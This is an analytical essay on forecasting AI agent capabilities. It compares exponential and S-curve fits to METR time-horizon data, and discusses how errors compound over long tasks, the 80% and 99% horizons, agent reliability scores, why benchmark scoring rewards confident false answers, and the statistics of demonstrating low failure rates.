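A product of S-curves slows in stages. While the base and reasoning parts are both far below their ceilings, their growth rates add, so if each would double every eight months alone, the product doubles every four. Once the base part levels off, the product doubles only every eight months, and once reasoning levels off too, growth stops. The paper also derives bounds for any number of evenly spaced S-curves multiplied together, which imply that proportional growth drops a step each time a curve passes its midpoint. Such a product can speed up, as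 horizons did in 2024, only if a new part is added along the way.

The two-part forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattened after that, so Mythos Preview, released in April, is no evidence against it. Later models are a better test. METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and called it a "substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check (METR, 2026). That judgement rests mainly on one task, training a small language model quickly and cheaply, and on information from Anthropic. In November, METR's update by Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

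That counts against the forecast but does not quite refute it. A doubling time fitted to many models changes slowly when only the last few depart from the trend, and Ge and colleagues expected a plateau "in the near future" without giving a level that a later measurement could contradict. They acknowledged other weaknesses. They compared the curves only on the data used for fitting, their models had more adjustable parameters than METR's, and the multiplication was an assumption. They presented an S-curve as a plausible alternative that forecasters should take seriously, and did not claim to have proved it.

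The two-part model also has no term for a third source of progress. Every forecast that lists today's sources and assumes each will run out has the same problem. Ge and colleagues note that other factors contributed and that they lacked the information to model them.

### Two ceilings, one early curve

Failed forecasts of a bend don't show that no bend is coming. Suppose that a time horizon starts at 2 hours in August 2025 and would double every four months if nothing held it back. The formula

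1 / horizon = 1 / ceiling + 1 / unlimited horizon

then gives a logistic curve for any ceiling one cares to choose. The table compares a ceiling of 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, with one of 10,000 hours, or about five working years.

| Date | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| December 2025 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| April 2026 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
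| August 2026 | 13.8 | 16.0 |
| December 2026 | 24 | 32 |
| August 2027 | 56 | 126 |
| April 2028 | 84 | 487 |
| August 2029 | 99 | 4,503 |

The two curves' ceilings differ by a factor of 100, but the curves are only 8% apart in April 2026. The upper end of METR's interval for the horizon of a model released that month is more than six times the lower end. By December 2026 the second curve is about a third higher than the first, still far too little to detect with intervals that wide. The first curve passes its inflection point in mid-2027 and the second in the autumn of 2029. Until shortly before mid-2027, almost any measured horizon is compatible with both curves.

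The same thing happens with METR's real data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* used a Bayesian model much like the one behind the ECI, which gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty. Difficulty tends to rise with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task. The paper tried four shapes for the change in ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law, and an S-curve with a ceiling. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon.

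All four fitted almost equally well, but their forecasts are years apart. Their scores for predicting held-out results differed by at most 6 points, and by at most 3 when the author added METR's older models.

| How ability grows | Average date for a one-month horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
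| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

METR says on its time-horizon page that a logistic curve is a poor fit because growth shows no sign of slowing. The reanalysis suggests a weaker conclusion, that the data give no reason to prefer a ceiling but can't exclude one. The S-curve, which levelled off below one month of human work, fitted as well as the other curves. The power law allowed growth to slow down or speed up, and the data favoured faster growth, so the analysis found no support for a gradual slowdown. A ceiling just beyond the longest horizons measured so far would not show in the data yet.

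Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. A longer record can rule out some odd curve shapes, but it can't show how progress behaves near a ceiling, because no model has been near one. The author also tried a curve that goes to infinity on a particular date, but the data did not change the estimate of that date from the author's prior assumptions.

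### The speed-up since 2024

The past rate of progress is easier to measure than the future ceiling. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time of METR's time horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that progress would be much faster that year, with 8-hour horizons by August, but they were wrong. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks, and *METR Time Horizons* put the new trend at tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. The tenfold rate matches METR's November figure, a doubling time of 3.6 months.

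Some of the change in January probably came from which models METR included. METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, because the rest were no longer available, needed too much work to run with the new software, or were too far behind the best models of their day to matter. A trend fitted mainly to recent models will mostly reflect the recent pace. But horizons kept up that pace in 2026, when a bend should have slowed them. Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, already more than the long-run trend implied. In March she wrote that her forecasts for software looked much too conservative.

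Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a newer version of the set of unusual machine-learning problems. The study compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a fixed date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early part of the record, scored its predictions for the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated the process. This is a much harder test than fitting past data, because using extra parameters to fit old noise doesn't improve a curve's predictions.

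On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, progress had clearly sped up. The best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so it was unclear from the study whether progress had sped up once or was still accelerating.

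A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 results best. Epoch points out that models taking this benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this setting. Epoch also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a break in the trend.

None of the study's eight curves has a ceiling, which limits what it can show about an S-curve. Epoch restricted most of them to a constant or rising rate of progress, and only the two that join or compare separate straight lines could have shown a slowdown. The result is good evidence that progress accelerated up to early 2026, but the study did not fairly test whether it had just begun to flatten.

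In separate work, Epoch dated the break in the ECI to April 2024, about five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. This timing seems to count against reasoning as the cause of the speed-up, but the estimated date would be too early if the new models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope. A bent line with no gap has to start turning early to make up the jump. Suppose the ECI had been rising by 8 points a year, and reasoning models raised it by 3 points at once and then by 15 points a year. The two trend lines, if extended, would meet 3 / (15 − 8) years, or about five months, before the jump.

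### Two companies, two dates

In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued on LessWrong that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up once, at different times. A chart of the best model at each date, whichever company made it, could then show two accelerations even if neither company accelerated twice. If a company has sped up only once, a steeper straight line may predict its later progress, but that forecast will soon be too low if the company keeps speeding up.

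The evidence for a recent speed-up in capability growth at Anthropic is fairly good, but the estimated size of the speed-up depends on which model marks the break in the trend. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it published two estimates based on its own version of the capability index. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold. With the break at Opus 4.6, one model later, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28-fold. The second estimate relied on about two months of progress.

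Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a more careful estimate that METR made that autumn. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks working with Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computation, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

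| METR's estimate for progress since October 2025 | Compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A third possible reason, based on nostalgebraist's argument, is that OpenAI may have already sped up before October 2025, in which case including its models raises the earlier rate and makes the later increase smaller.

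The choice of index matters too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear explanation of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's. His best guess was that Anthropic's includes more coding and work by agents, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with research, though it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers are confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they saw no strong diminishing returns or other bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

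Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose which findings depended on redacted material. It quotes Anthropic as saying that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a plausible motive. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on what caused the speed-up. They depend on it less for whether there was a speed-up, since they can compare the released models' scores with those of other companies' models.

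Whether the right figure is 1.1 or 2.9 matters a great deal for forecasting how soon AI might automate its own development. It matters much less for whether progress is bending into an S-curve, because every estimate in METR's range is above 1, which means none of them shows Anthropic slowing down.

### Tasks that programs can check

The three measures on which Epoch found acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can grade the answers and reinforcement learning works well. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different absolute levels. It also found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole.

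So the charts could keep rising while progress on messier work slowed. Naam gives the best evidence that this may be happening. An extrapolation from the ECI put the best 80%-success time horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for tasks inside the company and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

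One of the three objections he discusses is that some of the internal tasks may be impossible for a model. Suppose a model cannot do 15% of the tasks at each length because it lacks access to some file or person. It would then have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so its horizon would look very short even if it handled long tasks well. Impossible tasks might therefore explain a short horizon, but they don't explain as well why the horizon grew slowly between June and October, unless people also started giving the models more of them.

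Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This shows a gap between benchmark scores and performance at work at one point in time. To show that progress is slowing, Epoch would have to repeat the test on later models and grade how close each one comes to that standard.

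### Too few long tasks

A bend would show in the most recent part of the curve, which is also the least certain. Cotra explains that METR's older task set had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the time people need was guessed more often for the long ones. A statistician who works with METR commented under the Bayesian reanalysis that people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks. He had also heard that, for some tasks with both a guess and a measurement, only 60% of the guesses were within a factor of three of the measured time.

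With so few tasks, small technical changes can move the result by hours. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours. In early March it corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, and two days later Cotra gave the figure as about 12 hours.

ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by 14%, and that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time hardly changes in these analyses because most such errors shift every model's horizon in the same direction. However, the whole trend could bend if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, who finish faster, because the times for long tasks would then be misleadingly short. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check this.

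By June 2026 the older tasks were too easy to measure the limits of the best models. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's ability. The results were consistent with roughly on-trend progress, but without an upper limit it is hard to tell whether the model fell slightly short of the trend.

The longer tasks in the November update help with this, but every further doubling makes the problem worse. A long task has to be one connected piece of work, so METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Timing people is also expensive. If a professional costs $100 an hour, three attempts at each of 30 tasks that take 200 hours would cost $1.8 million. Each attempt would take about five working weeks, during which the best horizon would grow by about a quarter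 if it doubled every 3.6 months.

### The choice of vertical scale

Ge and colleagues tested for a bend in hours, while the Bayesian reanalysis tested for one in ability, which is roughly the logarithm of hours. Steady exponential growth gets ever steeper in hours but is a straight line in log-hours. A horizon that grew from 10 hours to 20, 35 and 55 in successive years would be accelerating in hours, because it gains 10, 15 and 20, but slowing in log-hours, because it grows by 100%, 75% and 57%.

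Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that neither scale is the right one, because a unit on either scale doesn't always represent the same amount of improvement, whereas a degree Celsius always represents the same rise in temperature. On this view, the shape of the curve depends partly on an arbitrary choice of units.

METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time people need to complete it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) let the relation take any smooth shape and found, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

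This probably exaggerates the speed-up of 2024. The best horizons were only a few minutes in early 2024 and had reached an hour and a half by April 2025, so models crossed the easy stretch during that period. But the ECI, which doesn't use human times, also sped up in 2024. The easy stretch can't explain the later growth either, because Fithian finds that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises almost in a straight line with log-time, and the best horizon still grew about tenfold between o3 in April 2025 and Mythos Preview a year later. If anything, Fithian's correction makes the recent growth look more impressive compared with the earlier growth.

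### What would settle the point

People who expect a bend and people who expect continued exponential growth would both have to publish a curve in advance, with an interval around it and a scale that they can't change afterwards. The curve predicting a bend would also need a ceiling. Epoch AI's method of scoring predictions could then compare them, provided the candidates included curves with a ceiling.

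The answer could come sooner with better measurements. In the example with ceilings of 100 and 10,000 hours, the two curves differ by a factor of 2.25 in August 2027 and 5.8 in April 2028. Intervals as wide as those METR reported for Mythos Preview would barely separate the curves by April 2028. If METR could measure horizons to within a factor of 1.5 either way, it could separate them by August 2027, eight months earlier. To do that, it would need many more tasks of at least 100 hours, with measured human completion times.

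Evidence of a bend would be convincing if several successive models from more than one company fell below the exponential forecast's interval on tasks still hard enough to leave room for improvement. The companies would also have to disclose how much computation and research effort went into each model, since progress can slow because developers put in less of either. The tests should also include work that only people can judge. If performance on that work levelled off while coding and mathematics kept improving, both sides would be right about part of AI, and a single curve for overall progress would hide the difference.

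## How errors accumulate over long tasks, and how fast they are falling

The usual trend in time horizons measures the length of tasks that an agent fails half the time. Critical work requires a failure rate of one in a hundred, or one in a million, and the tasks an agent can do that reliably are much shorter. How much shorter depends on how errors build up during a task.

### From one step to many

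Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. It then completes t steps with probability p^t. The number of steps H that it can complete with a success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, the agent completes 69 steps half the time, because ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) = 69.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
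|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | none |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that an agent's horizon, the length of task it can complete, can keep doubling while gains in step accuracy shrink. An agent that starts at 50% accuracy per step needs 71% to double its horizon, then 84%, 92% and 96% for each further doubling. If step accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9% and 99.99%, a benchmark made of single steps would show gains of 9, 0.9 and 0.09 points. Those gains look like a plateau, but the horizon grows about tenfold each time.

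The formula only converts one measure into another, so it gives no reason to expect step accuracy to keep rising. If errors stopped falling at one step in a thousand, the 50% horizon would stop growing at 693 steps. Critical work requires far fewer errors. To complete 1,000 steps with a 99.9% success rate, an agent can make no more than about one error per million steps.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

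Sinha and colleagues tested models on a long task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and had them answer without writing out their reasoning.

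All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Its accuracy must have averaged at most 95.5% over those 15 turns, which implies that it dropped after the first turn, and the turn-by-turn results confirm this.

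The drop could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length caused part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose.

They call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to pretraining, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more of them. People, by contrast, usually get better at a repetitive task with practice. Larger models were just as prone to self-conditioning, although they lasted for more turns.

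Models that reason before answering did not have it, and they also completed far more steps within a single turn. The last column below applies the step formula to those results and is only approximate.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, without reasoning | fewer than 4 | more than 1 in 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 | less than 1 in 140 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | about 1 in 620 |
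| GPT-5, with reasoning | over 2,100 | less than 1 in 3,000 |

R1 is the reasoning version of V3, so a change in training method cut the error rate more than tenfold here. This supports the optimists' claim that new methods can reduce errors much faster than scale does, but it is limited evidence. A pocket calculator does this exercise perfectly, and the scoring gave no credit for noticing and fixing a mistake, though real work often allows such corrections.

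### Ord's half-life and its revision

METR's tasks don't come divided into steps, but the same idea works with time. In May 2025 Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. The 50% time horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon at any other success rate p is

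T(p) = T(50%) × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, this gives horizons of about 5 hours at 80% success, 14 minutes at 99% and 1.4 minutes at 99.9%.

Ord withdrew the constant rate nine months later. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

chance of success = 0.5^((t / T(50%))^k)

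where t is the length of the task. If k is 1, this is the constant-rate model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and it barely changed as models improved. For METR's human professionals it was about 0.37.

For the same 50% horizon, an agent with a k of 0.6 does better on very long tasks and worse on short ones than an agent with a k of 1. On a 10-minute task, an agent with a 16-hour horizon fails 0.7% of the time if k is 1 and 4.4% of the time if k is 0.6. The table compares both curves with a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, the kind METR uses, drawn here through 50% success at 16 hours and 80% at 3 hours.

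| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Declining rate, k = 0.6 | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 3 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes | 68 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 3.7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 1 second | 14 seconds |

The last two curves are hard to tell apart at 50% and 80%, but at 99.9% they differ by a factor of 13. The gap was even bigger in Hamilton's own fits, where the declining-rate curve put the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve implied. METR's curve fitted slightly better. Ord still slightly prefers the declining-rate curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain".

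A falling failure rate might mean that agents get past the hard part of a task early, or it might come from mixing easy tasks with hard ones. If each task has its own constant failure rate, the agent fails the hard ones quickly, so most of the long tasks it completes are easy for their length. The average failure rate over all tasks then appears to fall, even though the rate for each task stays the same. Ord had already raised this possibility in the first essay.

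Repeated runs favour the second explanation. METR usually runs an agent on each task six times. A standard fit that assumes failures are independent from run to run predicts that all the runs on a task would agree about 60% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian report that the runs agreed 83% of the time. Whether an agent fails therefore depends a lot on the task, and less on bad luck during the attempt.

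### The measured 80% horizon

METR's own 80% figures are below Ord's original prediction. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview, over three hours, is second-hand, from Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant rate | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 42 minutes |
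| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | at least 5.2 hours | over 3 hours |

The gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is within the margin of error, but all three gaps are in the same direction. If the measurements are right, agents fail on fairly short tasks more often than we would expect from their 50% horizons, and extrapolating from those horizons to 99% with a constant failure rate will give estimates that are too optimistic.

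The measurements could be wrong, however. In METR's list of the measure's limitations, one of its main authors calls the 80% horizon an afterthought. METR fits a curve with only two adjustable numbers per model, so the 80% figure isn't independent of the 50% one. If a model gets better at very long tasks, its 80% horizon can even fall, because the whole curve flattens. Small errors in the fit also matter. METR (2026) reports that its March 2026 correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less.

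*How to game the METR plot* also reports that only 14 tasks fall in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models' 50% horizons lay during 2025. With 14 tasks, a success rate of 80% has a random error of about 11 percentage points either way.

The most serious criticism, that METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long, has not held up well. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* originally assumed that METR's number describes a task of average difficulty for its length. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the curve is fitted to all attempts on all tasks, including unusually hard ones, so the curve is closer to the success rate on a random task. The essay's author accepted that the original description was wrong.

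Their estimates still disagree. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 42 minutes, while the essay estimated about 5 minutes for a random task and 110 for an average one. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's. He thinks the essay's figure is low because it includes tasks whose human completion times were only guesses. If a task listed at 20 minutes really takes three hours, an agent that fails it appears to have failed a short task.

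Errors of that kind flatten the fitted curve and shorten the 80% horizon, so they could explain part of the shortfall against the constant-rate model. An 80% horizon for a leading model is probably right to within a factor of a few. That is accurate enough to show a trend over several years, but too imprecise for deciding whether to trust an agent with a particular 40-minute job.

### Comparison with people

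*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects to measuring time horizons at any fixed success rate, because people don't meet these rates on long tasks either. In METR's data, the fitted success rate of human professionals is about 22% on 16-hour tasks, and the essay extends the fitted curve to get 3% on one-month tasks. It proposes measuring the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as those professionals.

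By this measure GPT-5 reached about 4.5 hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon. The measure doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The essay projected that models would overtake METR's professionals at every task length in September 2026, or in April 2027 if people's true success rate on the 16-hour tasks was 80%. Mythos Preview succeeded on at least 50% of 16-hour tasks, well above the measured human rate.

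The human rate is a weak standard. METR plays it down because the participants had little incentive to finish long tasks and often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. People doing critical work have stronger reasons to finish and usually know the system they are working on. The comparison is useful to a hospital or an airline only if it uses the error rate of that organization's own staff on its own cases. The essay is right, though, that perhaps nobody has ever achieved 80% or 99% success on very long tasks.

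### How long each nine takes

In METR's original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. From this, Ord infers that agents' failure rates fell by the same factor at every stage of a task, halving about every seven months. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because both horizons are calculated from the same fitted curves, which have only two parameters each.

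Even if horizons at every success rate grow equally fast, failures on a given short task may not fall at the same pace. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, failures halve each time the 50% horizon doubles, so a tenfold cut, or one nine, takes 3.3 doublings. If k is 0.6, each doubling removes only about a third of the failures, and a tenfold cut takes 5.5 doublings. The table uses two doubling times, seven months from the original trend and 3.6 months from the recent one from Kinniment and colleagues.

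| 50% horizon doubles every | Time per nine, constant rate | Time per nine, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 23 months | 39 months |
| 3.6 months | 12 months | 20 months |

These waits are mostly shorter than the ones calculated earlier from computation alone, and the recent pace would be faster than the one Karpathy remembers from Tesla, where each tenfold cut in failures took about two years. At the recent pace, going from one failure in 100 to one in a billion would take between 7 and 12 years. But METR has not measured performance at success rates above 80%, and the calculation assumes that rare failures are as easy to eliminate as common ones. If some tasks contain a trap that models keep missing, the failure rate will not fall below the share of such tasks.

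### The same task, several times

An average success rate does not show whether an agent can repeat its successes. One measure of this, pass^k, requires success on all k attempts at the same task. (This k is unrelated to the k in Hamilton's curve.) The more familiar pass@k requires only one success in k attempts, so it rises as k increases, while pass^k falls.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of completing a given task eight times in a row. This probability, averaged over all tasks, is called pass^8. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has the same 90% average success rate, but its pass^8 is also 90%.

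METR's agents lie between these extremes. On tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. If "sometimes" means half the time, it would succeed six times out of six on about 34% of the tasks. If it had an even chance on every task, it would do so on under 2%.

An operator could use the second kind of agent for many tasks, because testing would show which ones to keep away from it. Those tests may not show how it would handle a new task unlike any of the tested ones. Repeating an attempt also does little for an agent that fails the same way every time, which limits how many errors voting among its answers can correct.

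### A score for reliability

Anthropic's survey of over 80,000 people found that unreliability was their most common concern about AI, according to Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields that manage dangerous failures, and turned them into twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions in a similar order, and use similar amounts of time and money.
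- Robustness: how much success drops when a tool times out, when the format of the data changes, or when someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher for successes than for failures.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks a rule, such as a ban on deleting data, and how much harm that does.

The researchers applied the measures to 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose clearly but the overall reliability score improved very little. Models from leading companies scored similarly, and the paper calls this an industry-wide plateau. It says consistency and predictability need the most work.

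It would be easy to read that as evidence that agents fail about as often as they did two years ago, but the score doesn't measure how often they fail. Take the measure of consistent outcomes. For a task with success rate p it is

(2p − 1)²

averaged over tasks. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the other half scores a perfect 1. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores only 0.64, although it fails a fifth as often. Part of the consistency score also goes down when an agent finds different routes to the right answer.

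Other parts of the score should rise with accuracy. As an agent approaches 100% on a benchmark, its outcomes have to become consistent. The predictability score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), should also rise. An agent that always gives its true average success rate as its confidence gets 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time. Because greater accuracy should raise the score in these ways, a nearly flat score suggests that models became more accurate without getting much better at recognising their own failures or coping with small changes in the task.

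If an agent can't recognise its own failures, operators don't know which cases to send to a person. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score and treat any decline in it as a separate constraint, because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would get a safety score of 0.99.

METR's trend is compatible with this one, because agents can complete much longer tasks at the same success rate and still fail unpredictably on the rest. METR's tasks also have fixed instructions and working tools, so they barely test the conditions where robustness matters.

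### Confident false statements

A false statement goes unnoticed unless someone checks it, and in a long task the agent may base its later steps on it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published in September 2025 by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives two reasons why models make false statements.

Some errors come from pretraining. Facts such as the birthdays of little-known people follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out and must learn them from its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear there only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about a fifth of such birthdays wrong. This prediction covers models that always answer and whose probabilities match the text well. A model could avoid these errors by declining to answer.

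The other reason is that most benchmarks discourage declining to answer. A correct answer earns a point, while a wrong one and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a model that guesses always scores at least as well as one that doesn't. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then lose a point on average by answering, so it should say "I don't know".

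OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, ranks higher on accuracy, although it makes almost three times as many false statements as the newer one. The newer model improved mainly by declining to answer more often. When it did answer, it was wrong 54% of the time, compared with 76% for o4-mini. In critical work, declining to answer helps only if someone else can handle the case.

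OpenAI reported in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 that 4.8% of the reasoning model's responses to prompts typical of ChatGPT users contained a major factual error, down from 22% for o3. That is about two thirds of a nine in four months, where a nine is a tenfold reduction in errors. The version of GPT-5 without long reasoning improved less, from 20.6% for GPT-4o to 11.6%.

Error rates don't always fall. On an OpenAI test of facts about public figures, o3 made false statements 33% of the time, twice as often as its predecessor o1. All these rates come from the developer and describe models that are now several generations old. They show that false statements can fall quickly when a company trains against them, but can rise when it concentrates on something else. Even the lowest rate is nearly one response in twenty, which is not much better than 90% reliability (a single nine).

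### What would settle the point

Researchers would answer the question sooner with short tasks than with long ones. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

With 300 sound tasks of about 10 minutes each, the curves in this section would be easy to tell apart. An agent with a 16-hour horizon should fail about 2 of them if its failure rate is constant and about 13 if k is 0.6. One human attempt at every task would take 50 hours of professional time, far less than timing people on tasks that last for weeks. The hard part would be writing 300 short tasks that differ enough to catch rare mistakes.

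Testers would then have to run successive models on the same set, several times each, and publish the failure rate next to the 50% horizon. If failures halve whenever the horizon doubles, reliability is keeping up with task length. If they fall by only a third, each extra nine of reliability (a tenfold cut in failures) will take about 70% longer. If failures stop falling while the horizon keeps growing, the pessimists are right about critical uses, even if agents can finish very long tasks half the time.

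The runs should include reworded instructions and failing tools, and the agents should state their confidence before anyone marks the result. For factual questions, testers would use questions the developers have never seen and report wrong answers and refusals separately for each model generation. If wrong answers fell while refusals stayed level, the model would be answering more questions correctly, but if refusals rose by the same amount, it would only be leaving more of the difficult questions for someone else to answer.

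## Whether a very low failure rate can be demonstrated

METR thinks it would need 300 tasks to measure a 99% horizon, and that many tasks can only measure failure rates of around one in a hundred. Critical uses often require rates thousands or millions of times lower, which would take thousands or millions of times as many tests. A model could therefore be safe enough for a critical use without anyone being able to show it beforehand.

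### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out any value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So

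p ≈ 3 / n

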